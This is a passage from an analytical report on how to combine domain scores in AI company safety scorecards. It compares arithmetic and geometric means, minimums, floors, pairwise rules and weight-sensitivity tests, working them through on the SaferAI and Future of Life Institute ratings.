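With four domains of equal weight, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. In the SaferAI ratings by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic scores 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance. Under the arithmetic mean, Anthropic could lose all 21 points for risk analysis and make up for them with 21 more points for governance. Under the geometric mean, governance has to rise by the same factor by which risk analysis falls. If risk analysis halved to 10.5%, governance would have to double to 98%. If risk analysis fell below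 10.3%, even a governance score of 100% would not be enough, and a zero in any domain would make the composite zero.

The geometric mean is therefore only partly compensatory. A company can still offset weakness in one domain with strength in another, but each further point lost in the weak domain requires a larger gain in the strong one.

The strictest rule takes the lowest score and ignores the rest:

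minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Nothing offsets anything here, and the weights drop out of the calculation altogether.

All three rules belong to one family, the power means:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. In between, at −1, is the harmonic mean. For small changes, the number of points in domain i that make up for one lost point in domain j is

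trade-off rate = (wⱼ / wᵢ) × (xᵢ / xⱼ)^(1−p)

At p = 1 the second factor disappears and only the weights matter. For Anthropic's governance and risk analysis scores, with equal weights, the rate is 1 under the arithmetic mean, 49 / 21 = 2.3 under the geometric mean and 5.4 under the harmonic mean. Choosing p means deciding how fast the rate should rise as the gap between the two scores widens.

### SaferAI's ratings under other rules

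OpenAI's four scores, in the same order as Anthropic's, are 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. They are lower on average but more even, so the ranking of the two companies depends on p (own calculation from the published percentages):

| Rule | p | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | **34.3** | 33.3 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 32.4 | **33.0** |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 30.6 | **32.8** |
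| Minimum | −∞ | 21 | **28** |

The lead changes hands at a p of about 0.4. An approximation shows why. When a company's scores aren't too far apart, its geometric mean is roughly

arithmetic mean − variance / (2 × arithmetic mean)

where the variance measures how much the company's own scores differ from one domain to the next. Anthropic loses 1.9 points for unevenness and OpenAI 0.2, which is more than enough to cancel Anthropic's one-point lead.

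Because the published scores are rounded, each could be off by up to half a point. Rounding could therefore erase Anthropic's lead on the arithmetic mean but not reverse it. It could reverse OpenAI's 0.7-point lead on the geometric mean only if most of the eight scores were off in the direction that favours Anthropic. It could not close the seven-point gap on the minimum.

Here are all twelve companies, with equal weights for the four dimensions:

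| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Weakest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 | Risk analysis |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 | Risk analysis |
| G42 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 17 | Risk identification |
| Meta | 21.3 | 20.8 | 15 | Risk governance |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3 | 19.2 | 11 | Risk governance |
| Microsoft | 18.0 | 15.7 | 7 | Risk identification |
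| Amazon | 18.0 | 17.3 | 11 | Risk identification |
| xAI | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 | Risk treatment |
| NVIDIA | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 | Risk analysis |
| Magic | 11.0 | 10.8 | 8 | Risk treatment |
| Naver | 9.8 | 9.0 | 7 | Identification and analysis |
| Cohere | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5 | Risk analysis |

Switching to the geometric mean leaves most of the ranking unchanged. Apart from the change at the top, Amazon moves ahead of Microsoft, breaking their tie, and NVIDIA passes xAI. Using the minimum affects xAI much more, dropping it from eighth place to a tie for last with Cohere.

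xAI is a good example of what an average can hide. According to Stelling and colleagues, its account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, in five concrete steps, is the best practice in the industry. But its framework says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and it scored 0% for security measures. A reader of the 16% overall score would have no idea that the company describes the danger better than almost anyone and says next to nothing about keeping its models out of the wrong hands.

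Changing how the dimensions are combined reveals only some of the weaknesses hidden by averaging at lower levels. xAI's zero for security had already been averaged into its 5% for risk treatment before that step. Assessors could instead apply the geometric mean to the 65 criteria, but then every company would score zero, because none of the twelve commits to non-interference with evaluation findings. They have to decide at which level a zero should make the whole score zero, and a zero on most individual criteria clearly shouldn't.

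### The Future of Life Institute's grades and the trouble with zeros

If each company's composite score were its lowest domain grade, the July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. These are the companies' Existential Safety grades, since no company has a lower letter grade in any other domain. Removing the other five domains from the index would therefore not change any company's result. Existential Safety would determine all the differences between companies, whereas it now contributes the least to them.

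The geometric mean leaves the top three in the same order, with Anthropic at 2.45, OpenAI at 2.05 and Google DeepMind at 1.87 (own calculation from the printed letter grades). Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, so no rule that rewards higher scores can reverse their order using the letter grades alone. The finer scores behind the letters might change the order.

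The other six companies each have at least one F. If an F is worth 0, they all get a geometric mean of 0, and Meta, with one F, ties with Mistral, which has five.

A common repair is to replace each zero with a small positive number, but the size of that number is arbitrary and matters a lot:

| Company | Number of Fs | F counts as 0.01 | F counts as 0.1 | F counts as 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
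| Meta | 1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Z.ai | 3 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

Meta's score is 27 times Mistral's in the first column and 2.5 times Mistral's in the last. If FLI rounded scores down to letter grades, as it seems to now, Meta would get an F in the first column and a D- in the other two.

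The order stays the same here, but in other cases it can depend on which small number replaces the zero, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose Company A has grades worth 3, 3 and 0, and Company B has 1, 1 and 1. B's geometric mean is 1. If 0.1 replaces the zero, A's geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9, or about 0.97, and B ranks higher. If 0.2 replaces it, A's is about 1.22 and A ranks higher.

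Adding a constant to every score before multiplying has the same defect. With 0.1 added, B wins, and with 1 added, A wins. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, since the constant raises all the averages equally. The geometric mean needs a scale on which zero has a real meaning, so that a score of 2 is twice as good as a score of 1, which isn't true of letter grades.

Designers can also set the zero point so low that nobody will score zero. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which has used a geometric mean since 2010, sets zero for life expectancy at 20 years, far below that of any country. This approach is harder to apply to AI companies, because some of them do nothing in a domain.

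FLI has a better option than any of these, which is to use its unrounded domain scores, because many of its Fs stand for scores above zero. A domain score is exactly zero only if every reviewer gave an F. Mistral's published score is 0.33, so its six domain scores add up to about 2. Its D- for Information Sharing accounts for between 0.7 and 1.0 of that, if FLI rounds down, which leaves an average of roughly 0.2 for the five Fs (own calculation). With the unrounded scores, FLI could compute a geometric mean for most companies without inventing a number to replace zeros. The composite would still be zero if every reviewer gave an F in some domain, but that zero would reflect the panel's view rather than the rounding.

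### Floors and caps

Assessors can keep the arithmetic mean and add a condition to it. A floor is a minimum score in a domain that a company needs for a given overall grade:

overall grade g is available only if xᵢ ≥ fᵢ(g) in every domain i

Here fᵢ(g) is the floor in domain i for grade g. A cap limits the overall grade when one particular score is too low:

overall score = the smaller of S and c, if xᵢ is below the threshold t

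S is the ordinary composite and c is the cap. Floors and caps have much the same effect, since a company that misses the floor for a C is capped just below a C. Assessors tend to use floors for all domains at once and a cap for one domain they especially care about.

Three invented floors show how this would work on the July 2026 grades:

| Floor | Company affected | Change in overall grade |
|---|---|---|
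| No D or higher with an F in any domain | Meta | D+ to D- |
| No C or higher without at least a D+ in every domain | Google DeepMind | C to C- |
| No C+ or higher without at least a C- in every domain | Anthropic | C+ to C |

Each floor changes one company's grade, in each case because of its Existential Safety score. The first floor seems the easiest to defend, since a company with no serious preparation for the worst outcomes arguably shouldn't get a passing grade. But it would give Meta the same grade as Z.ai, whose composite score is a third lower.

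Ratings in older fields use both devices. Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars, scores each car in several areas and sets a minimum in every area for each number of stars. A car that protects its driver very well can therefore lose stars because it is dangerous to pedestrians. The US agency that runs Medicare caps its star ratings for hospitals. From 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety of care can't get more than four of the five stars. This protects the meaning of the top rating without changing the rating of any hospital that would have had four stars or fewer.

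The hospital cap is relative, since some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, however well they perform. This works tolerably with thousands of hospitals but would work badly with nine AI companies, six of which tie for last place in Existential Safety. A relative threshold also falls if the whole industry gets worse. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in the companies' own policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, and under Anthropic's, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A floor for a safety score should be an absolute standard, like Euro NCAP's.

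The clearest recommendation of floors for AI comes from the four-pillar pluralism index. For procurement and safety-critical uses, Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* recommends floors for the overall score, for each pillar, and for coverage, the share of indicators on which the assessors found evidence. It recommends that buyers apply these floors to the lower-bound score, which counts anything unknown as zero. It also lists items for buyers to confirm, which are in effect floors on single indicators. These include a process for handling vulnerability reports, a complaints channel with stated response times, and a current document describing the model and its limits.

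The paper doesn't propose numbers for the floors, and buyers would have to set them low. OpenAI has the highest score in the pilot, 0.32 out of 1, which counts only the indicators with evidence. The lower-bound score can't be higher than that, so a floor of one third would exclude every company. Coverage is only about 40% for OpenAI and about 18% for the median company. If OpenAI's coverage were the same in every pillar, its lower-bound score would be 0.32 × 0.40, or about 0.13 (own calculation).

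Mushkani also suggests a gentler response to a low pillar score, in which the buyer makes demands before signing. The buyer would request a plan for consultation and complaints if the participation score were weak, or audit documents if the accountability score were weak. Like a floor, this draws attention to a weakness, but it doesn't exclude a company because of one number.

A chatbot buyer who worries about one hazard could also require a minimum score for it and ignore the average. MLCommons' benchmark paper *AILuminate* (2025) says its results should be interpreted strictly as measurements in specific hazard categories and use cases.

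### Counting wins between pairs of companies

A different kind of rule compares companies two at a time and ignores how far apart they are. For companies a and b, assessors add up the weights of the domains in which each does better and split the weight of any tie:

N(a, b) = total weight of the domains where a scores higher + half the weight of the domains where they tie

If N(a, b) is more than one half, a ranks above b. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed this rule for elections in the 18th century, with voters in place of domains. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo recommended a version for composite indicators in 2009, partly because people usually intend weights to express importance. When only wins count, the weights don't set a rate for trading one domain off against another, and a domain with a weight of 30% has 30% of the votes.

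Anthropic and OpenAI tie two to two in SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI wins risk identification and risk analysis, and Anthropic wins the other two.

This rule suits letter grades because it needs only their order, so it doesn't matter whether the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 points or 0.3. But it discards a lot of information, including the size of each gap. On FLI's letter grades, xAI beats Z.ai by two domains to one, with three ties, although Z.ai has the higher published score, 0.88 to 0.65. xAI is slightly ahead in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. Z.ai is ahead in Current Harms, with a C- to xAI's F. That gap is wider than the other two combined but counts as only one win. The three tied domains may also differ in their finer scores, which could change the result.

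The better-known problem is that the results can go round in a circle. SaferAI's ratings come within one vote of this:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |

Meta beats Google DeepMind in three of the four domains, and Google DeepMind beats G42 in three. Meta and G42 win two domains each, although the first two results would suggest an easy win for Meta. If assessors raised the weight of governance to 28% and lowered the other three to 24%, G42 would beat Meta by 52% to 48%, while the other two results would stand. The rankings would then form a cycle, with Meta above Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind above G42, and G42 above Meta.

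John Kemeny proposed a solution in 1959. For each possible order of the companies, assessors add up N(a, b) for every pair in which a ranks above b, then choose the order with the highest total. With the 28% weight for governance, the order Meta, Google DeepMind, G42 gets 0.76 + 0.48 + 0.72 = 1.96. The next best, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind, gets 1.56. Meta therefore comes first and G42 last, even though G42 beats Meta when the two are compared directly (own calculation).

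If Google DeepMind withdrew its framework and left the ratings, only Meta and G42 would remain, and G42 would rank first. Their order depends on whether a third company takes part, even though neither has changed its policy. With an arithmetic mean of absolute scores, one company's departure can't change the order of the others.

That dependence would be hard to explain to G42, and a company could reasonably suspect that the assessors had chosen the field to suit a rival. Pairwise rules also only rank companies, so they can't show that even the top company is inadequate, which is one of the main findings of both FLI and SaferAI. They are more useful for checking whether a lead in the composite comes from one very high score. G42's third place in the published ratings is an example, because its governance score is 27 points above Google DeepMind's but it scores lower in every other domain.

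### When a weakness should count for more

Whether safety scores should be compensatory depends mostly on how the domains work together. Suppose a company has two safeguards, each with some chance of stopping a harm, and they fail independently of each other. Company A has one very good safeguard and one very poor one, and Company B has two middling ones:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
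| Chance that each safeguard works | 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented, if both must work | 9% | **25%** |
| Harm prevented, if one is enough | **91%** | 75% |

If both safeguards must work, the chance of preventing the harm is the product of their individual chances of working. The geometric mean is a root of the same product, so it always ranks such companies correctly. If one safeguard is enough, a strong one almost completely makes up for a weak one, and B's even scores are a disadvantage. The arithmetic mean is the same for A and B in both cases.

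Strength in one of SaferAI's dimensions seems less able to offset weakness in another, because the dimensions depend on each other. A company has to identify a risk before it can set a limit for it, and it needs the limit to know how strong its protections must be. Stelling and colleagues say that gaps in these early steps may constrain the activities that depend on them. The frameworks they assess are also supposed to set minimum levels of protection, which transparency can't replace. Once a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company must have a matching level of protection, and it should pause if it can't achieve that.

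This is a good argument for combining SaferAI's dimensions with a geometric mean, which would put OpenAI first. It isn't conclusive, because the scores measure how thoroughly a document covers a subject, not how likely a protection is to work. Still, if a scorecard is based on the theory that the steps depend on each other, its designers should explain why they use a rule that lets a high score on one step offset a low score on another.

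SaferAI's exception to weighted averaging, taking the higher of two scores, suits cases where one safeguard can stand in for another. For security measures, a company receives either its score for outside verification or a weighted average of two other scores, whichever is higher. Those two scores rate how precisely the company defines the measures and its proof that they are sufficient. Measures against misuse are scored the same way. Taking the higher score is the opposite of taking the minimum, and is the limit of the power mean as p approaches infinity.

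In these two places, SaferAI's rule did not change any company's score, because no company scored higher for outside verification than for its own measures (own calculation from the paper's detailed scores). G42 came closest, with 25% for outside verification and 30% for its own measures against misuse. The rule would also give a company with good internal tests and a good external check the same score as one with only the internal tests, although the first company is safer because the external check may catch what the internal tests miss.

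FLI's domains are harder to see as links in a chain. A chatbot encouraging self-harm and a future system escaping control are separate harms, and preventing one does little to prevent the other. The total expected harm is therefore the sum of the expected harm from each, so a weighted arithmetic mean is the natural way to combine the scores. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is far worse than everything else can give it more weight.

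Supporters of non-compensatory rules reply that some harm can't be undone. Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation learned safety from their accidents, and that an irreversible or global catastrophe would leave no opportunity to learn. A good record on current harms would also be worth nothing to people who didn't survive. In symbols, if p is the probability of catastrophe and h is the share of the remaining value that ordinary harms destroy, what is left is

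(1 − p) × (1 − h) = 1 − p − h + ph

This product differs from a simple sum only by the last term, which is small unless both p and h are large. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and ordinary harms that destroy 5% of the value, that term is half a percentage point. Irreversibility is an excellent reason to give catastrophic risk a lot of weight, but it is a weaker reason to use the geometric mean than the product form suggests.

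A moral version of the argument is stronger. One can hold that anyone who builds a potentially catastrophic technology owes the public a minimum of care, and that being open about its system prompts doesn't excuse a company from this duty. A floor reflects that view more exactly than a heavy weight does. It also lets companies trade one strength for another once they have met the minimum.

The main practical objection to all non-compensatory rules is that one unreliable score can determine the composite. Suppose a company deserves 30% in each of four domains, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The arithmetic mean will average 30%, with a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, because the errors partly cancel. The minimum will average about 25%, because it is always the score with the most negative error. With six domains it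 would average about 24%, so merely adding domains to a scorecard would make every company look worse (own calculation).

SaferAI's paper contains a small example of such an error. Its results table gives OpenAI 28% for risk analysis and 35% for governance, while a detailed table in the appendix gives 25% and 39%. The two differences nearly cancel, so using the appendix figures raises OpenAI's arithmetic mean only from 33.3% to 33.5% and leaves its geometric mean at 33.0%. Its minimum falls from 28% to 25%, still above Anthropic's 21%. The same company leads under each of the three rules whichever table is used.

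Floors have the same weakness near the threshold. Suppose three of FLI's reviewers give a company an F, a D- and a D in some domain. The average is 0.57, which is an F. If the first reviewer gave a D- instead, the average would be 0.80, which is a D-. Under the ordinary rule, that change adds 0.04 points to the composite. Under a rule that bars any company with an F in a domain from an overall grade of D or higher, it could raise the overall grade from a D- to a B. Similarly, if SaferAI's ratings had a floor of 15% in every dimension, Meta would pass and Google DeepMind would fail, although their overall scores are one point apart.

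A strict rule can also discourage useful work. If a company's overall score were its lowest domain score, xAI could raise its other three scores to 100% and still get 5%. Six of FLI's nine companies would get an F, and no improvement outside Existential Safety would change that grade. This would remove much of the reputational incentive that both organisations hope to create.

The geometric mean gives companies better incentives than either extreme. If xAI raised its score for risk treatment from 5% to 6%, its geometric mean would rise by about 0.65 points. Raising its score for risk identification from 22% to 23% would add only 0.15. Under the arithmetic mean, either change would add 0.25. The geometric mean would therefore give the company a strong reason to work on its weakest domain, while still giving it some credit for other improvements.

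No single averaging rule suits every part of a scorecard, so assessors can use more than one. A geometric mean makes sense for steps that depend on each other, as long as the scale has a meaningful zero. An arithmetic mean weighted by severity is better for separate harms.

Floors work best on facts that leave little room for error, such as whether a company has published a safety framework. Choosing between an F and a D- for existential safety often leaves more room for error. FLI could require a published framework for any grade of C or higher. None of the nine grades would change today, because the four companies without a framework all have a D- or an F. The floor would matter if one of them later raised its average through benchmark results and signed pledges while still having no plan for a dangerous model.

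## Testing whether the order of companies survives other weights

Because people can defend different weights, an assessor who ranks one company above another should check whether that order depends on the weights. The checks below go from simplest to most laborious, and the early ones often make the later ones unnecessary. All reweighted results were calculated for this report from published grades and percentages.

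### Dominance

One company dominates another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. The difference between their composite scores is

S(a) − S(b) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b))

If a dominates b, no term in this sum can be negative, so a can't fall behind b under any weights. An assessor only needs to test pairs in which neither company dominates the other.

The nine companies in the July 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) make 36 pairs. In 31 of them, one company dominates the other, meaning that its printed letter grades match or beat the other's in every domain, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. Anthropic dominates every other company, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind dominates Meta. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud can pass Meta, because both have a C- for Current Harms and Meta has a D-. In the other three pairs,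 xAI could change places with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

The letters are only a rough guide, though, because FLI appears to round scores down to a letter. In FLI's December 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98, 0.02 short of a D, and got a D-. (The text of the July edition gives OpenAI a C+ for its 2.28, but the table gives it a C, which is consistent with rounding down.) Anthropic doesn't actually dominate OpenAI in July, because OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, where both got a C+. It did in December, when FLI reported that Anthropic had the best score in every domain.

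If FLI does round down, a company's lead is certain to hold under any weights only when the company has a higher letter in all six domains. Each of the top three companies has such a lead over each of the other six, so 18 pairs are certain to keep their order. Alibaba Cloud's lead over Z.ai on the letters doesn't meet this condition, and Z.ai is ahead in the published scores.

Dominance determines the order of companies less often in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, which make 66 pairs, and one company dominates the other in 33 of them. Anthropic and OpenAI each dominate nine companies, but neither dominates the other.

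### The weight at which two companies swap

For a pair that dominance leaves open, an assessor can calculate how far a weight must move before the order changes. Suppose domain k has weight w and the other domains share the rest equally. Let d be company a's lead over company b in domain k, and m its average lead in the other domains. The composites are equal when

wd + (1 − w)m = 0, which means w = m / (m − d)

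The formula gives a usable weight only if d and m have opposite signs.

On the July letter grades, Meta trails Alibaba Cloud by 1.0 point in Current Harms. Meta leads by 1.3 in Risk Assessment, 1.0 in Safety Frameworks, 0.6 in governance and 0.3 in Information Sharing, and the two tie in Existential Safety. Meta's average lead across those five domains is 3.2 / 5 = 0.64. If the five keep equal weights, Alibaba Cloud passes Meta when the weight of Current Harms rises from its present 16.7% to more than 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%.

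Each letter grade covers a range of scores, but the published overall scores help estimate the weight on Current Harms at which Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta. Meta's 1.32 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 differ by 0.45, so the sums of their six domain scores differ by 2.70. In Current Harms, Meta's D- covers scores from 0.7 to 1.0 and Alibaba Cloud's C- covers scores from 1.7 to 2.0, so Alibaba Cloud leads that domain by 0.7 to 1.3 points. It would therefore overtake Meta at a weight somewhere between 38% and 50%, which is more than twice the present weight even at the low end.

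The next table gives the same calculation for other close pairs. The ranges allow for rounding in the published figures. The other domains share the remaining weight equally.

| Scorecard | Leader and challenger | Domain whose weight changes | Present weight | The challenger passes if the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Risk Assessment | 16.7% | rises above 57%, or higher |
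| FLI, July 2026 | Meta, Alibaba Cloud | Current Harms | 16.7% | rises above 38–50% |
| FLI, December 2025 | xAI, Z.ai | Current Harms | 16.7% | rises above 19–31% |
| FLI, December 2025 | xAI, Meta | Current Harms | 16.7% | rises above 20–26% |
| SaferAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Risk governance | 25% | falls below 13–25% |
| SaferAI | G42, Meta | Risk governance | 25% | falls below 10–18% |
| SaferAI | Meta, Google DeepMind | Risk treatment | 25% | rises above 25–44% |

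OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in Risk Assessment, which their shared C+ grade hides, must be less than 0.4 points. Even with a lead of 0.4, Risk Assessment would need 57% of the weight to put OpenAI first, and a smaller lead would require more. Anthropic's first place is therefore nearly as secure as it would be if no company outscored it in any domain.

Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's ratings is much weaker. OpenAI leads Anthropic by 6 points in risk identification and 7 in risk analysis, and trails by 3 in risk treatment and 14 in governance. If the published percentages are exact and the other three dimensions are weighted equally, OpenAI takes first place when governance's weight falls below 19.2%. With the slightly different scores for OpenAI in the paper's appendix, the threshold is 18.9%. A designer could reasonably weight governance at 18% and the other dimensions at a little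 over 27% each, which would put OpenAI first.

The December edition of FLI's index was also fragile, though lower down. The five companies from fourth to eighth place, xAI to Alibaba Cloud, had overall scores between 1.17 and 0.98. xAI came fourth despite an F for Current Harms, largely thanks to a C for Information Sharing. Suppose FLI had doubled the weight of Current Harms to a third and given the other five domains 13.3% each. Starting from a published score S and a Current Harms score h, a company's new composite would be 0.8S + 0.2h:

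| Company | Published score | Current Harms | New composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | D+ | 1.14 to 1.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | D | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D+ | 1.08 to 1.16 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | D+ | 1.04 to 1.12 |
| xAI | 1.17 | F | 0.94 to 1.08 |

Meta and Z.ai would pass xAI whatever the exact scores behind the letter grades. DeepSeek almost certainly would too, leaving xAI seventh or eighth. Averaging the letter grades alone wouldn't have reproduced the original order, because it puts Z.ai fourth.

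xAI did fall to seventh in the following edition, but not because of a change in the domain weights. Its letters dropped in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, governance and Information Sharing.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

Assessors can also drop each domain in turn and share its weight equally among the others. This test is crude, but it shows which companies' ranks depend on a single domain, and assessors can run it without deciding what the right weights are.

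In FLI's July 2026 scores, the top four companies keep their places if any one domain is dropped. This holds for every combination of domain scores that fits both the letter grades and the published totals. When averages are calculated from the letter grades, only dropping Current Harms reverses the order of any two companies. It lifts xAI from seventh to fifth, with an average of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai.

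That last result is less certain than the letter grades make it look. Based on the published totals, the average without Current Harms is between 0.64 and 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud, between 0.66 and 0.72 for Z.ai, and between 0.64 and 0.78 for xAI. xAI is certain to pass both companies only if its F stands for a score below about 0.25. If one of its reviewers gave it a decent grade for Current Harms, removing the domain would help it less. FLI could settle this by releasing the average score in each domain, which would not reveal any one reviewer's grades. Until then, outsiders should request those figures and report ranges for companies with close scores instead of ranking them.

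Dropping a single domain could have moved Meta up or down in the December ranking. Without Information Sharing, where it had a D-, Meta would have risen from sixth to fourth. Without Safety Frameworks, where it had a D+ and three of its four nearest rivals had a D- or an F, it would almost certainly have fallen to seventh or eighth. Meta would therefore have looked better to a reader who cares about written safety plans than to one who cares about openness.

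These are the ranks in SaferAI's ratings when one dimension drops out:

| Company | All four dimensions | Without risk identification | Without risk analysis | Without risk treatment | Without risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3= |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3= |
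| Microsoft | 6= | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7= |
| Amazon | 6= | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| xAI | 8 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7= |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10= | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver | 11 | 10= | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |

Rounding can account for differences of up to one percentage point between these three-dimension averages. Without risk analysis, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta are within 0.7 points of each other, so their order means little. Several other changes in rank are too large for rounding to explain. Without governance, OpenAI passes Anthropic by 3.3 points, and G42, which scored 38% on governance, falls from third to fifth. Without risk treatment, xAI, which scored 5% on it, rises to fifth, and Microsoft falls to ninth because risk treatment is its best dimension.

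SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so a reader who suspects it of favouring the company now knows to check the scores and reasoning for the governance criteria. The test doesn't show that those scores are wrong.

### Random weights

The tests so far change one weight at a time. To vary all of them together, assessors draw many random sets of weights, recompute the ranking for each, and report how often and how far each company moves.

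Evaluators who test the order with random weights have to say which distribution the weights come from. A common choice makes every possible combination of weights equally likely. Evaluators can draw from it by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 for each domain, calculating −ln u, and dividing each result by the total of the results. Dividing the original random numbers by their total instead would produce too many sets of nearly equal weights.

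Analysts usually draw several thousand sets by computer. For two companies under this distribution, one can also calculate the share of sets that favours each of them exactly, and more draws would only bring a simulation closer to that figure. If just one domain favours the trailing company, by c points, and the others favour the leader by a₁, a₂ and so on, the trailing company wins in a share of

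c / (c + a₁) × c / (c + a₂) × …

For Alibaba Cloud against Meta on the July letters, c is 1.0 and the leads on the other side are 1.3, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. The share is 1/2.3 × 1/2.0 × 1/1.6 × 1/1.3, or 10%. The tied domain doesn't affect the result. Pairs with several domains on each side need a longer formula based on the same reasoning.

The tables below use exact shares from this distribution. A company's average rank is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the share of weight sets in which the rival beats it. The range covers every rank a company can have when all domains have some weight, however small. FLI's July letters give:

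| Company | Published rank | Range of ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Meta | 4 | 4–6 | 4.2 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5–7 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 4–6 | 5.1 |
| xAI | 7 | 5–8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 7–8 | 7.9 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Meta stays fourth in about 90% of the sets of weights. xAI moves above Z.ai in 40% and above Alibaba Cloud in 22%, and falls below DeepSeek in 14%. All nine companies keep their equal-weight order in 45% of the sets, if that order is taken from the letter grades, with Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

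The top ranks are fixed when the test uses letter grades, but companies with the same letter can have different scores. If OpenAI's hidden lead in Risk Assessment were as large as a shared C+ allows, and the letters gave the other gaps correctly, OpenAI would come first in about 2% of the weight sets, which hardly matters. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud matters more, because their hidden scores must either reverse at least one gap that the letters show or add a gap where the letters are the same. A random-weight test on letters can't detect either.

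SaferAI's percentages give much wider ranges:

| Company | Published rank | Range of ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–3 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1–3 | 1.6 |
| G42 | 3 | 2–6 | 3.7 |
| Meta | 4 | 2–9 | 4.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 3–10 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 6= | 3–10 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | 6= | 4–9 | 6.5 |
| xAI | 8 | 4–12 | 7.5 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 4–10 | 8.0 |
| Magic | 10 | 8–12 | 10.2 |
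| Naver | 11 | 7–12 | 10.8 |
| Cohere | 12 | 9–12 | 11.7 |

Anthropic comes first in 57% of the sets of weights and OpenAI in 43%. No other company can come first under any weights, because OpenAI or Anthropic dominates each of them. The claim that Anthropic leads OpenAI is only slightly better supported than the reverse. Microsoft and Amazon tie under equal weights, and Microsoft scores higher in 49% of the sets and Amazon in 51%.

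The ranges can mislead, since a company may reach one end of its range only under a tiny set of unusual weights. Amazon can come fourth only when governance has well over half the weight, risk treatment has almost none, and the other two dimensions have shares within a narrow band. xAI's range is more informative. The company can come fourth or last because its scores vary widely across dimensions, with 22% for risk identification and 5% for risk treatment.

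### Measuring agreement with Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ (the Greek letter tau) condenses the comparison of two rankings into one number. Take every pair of companies and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). With n companies,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. In this version, a pair that ties in either ranking counts towards neither C nor D. Another version, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for ties.

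Under equal weights, the order of the top five companies in SaferAI's ratings is Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind. Without governance, it is OpenAI, Anthropic, then Meta and Google DeepMind tied, then G42. Of the ten pairs, six keep their order, one ties (Meta and Google DeepMind), and three reverse: Anthropic and OpenAI, G42 and Meta, and G42 and Google DeepMind. So τ = (6 − 3) / 10 = 0.30.

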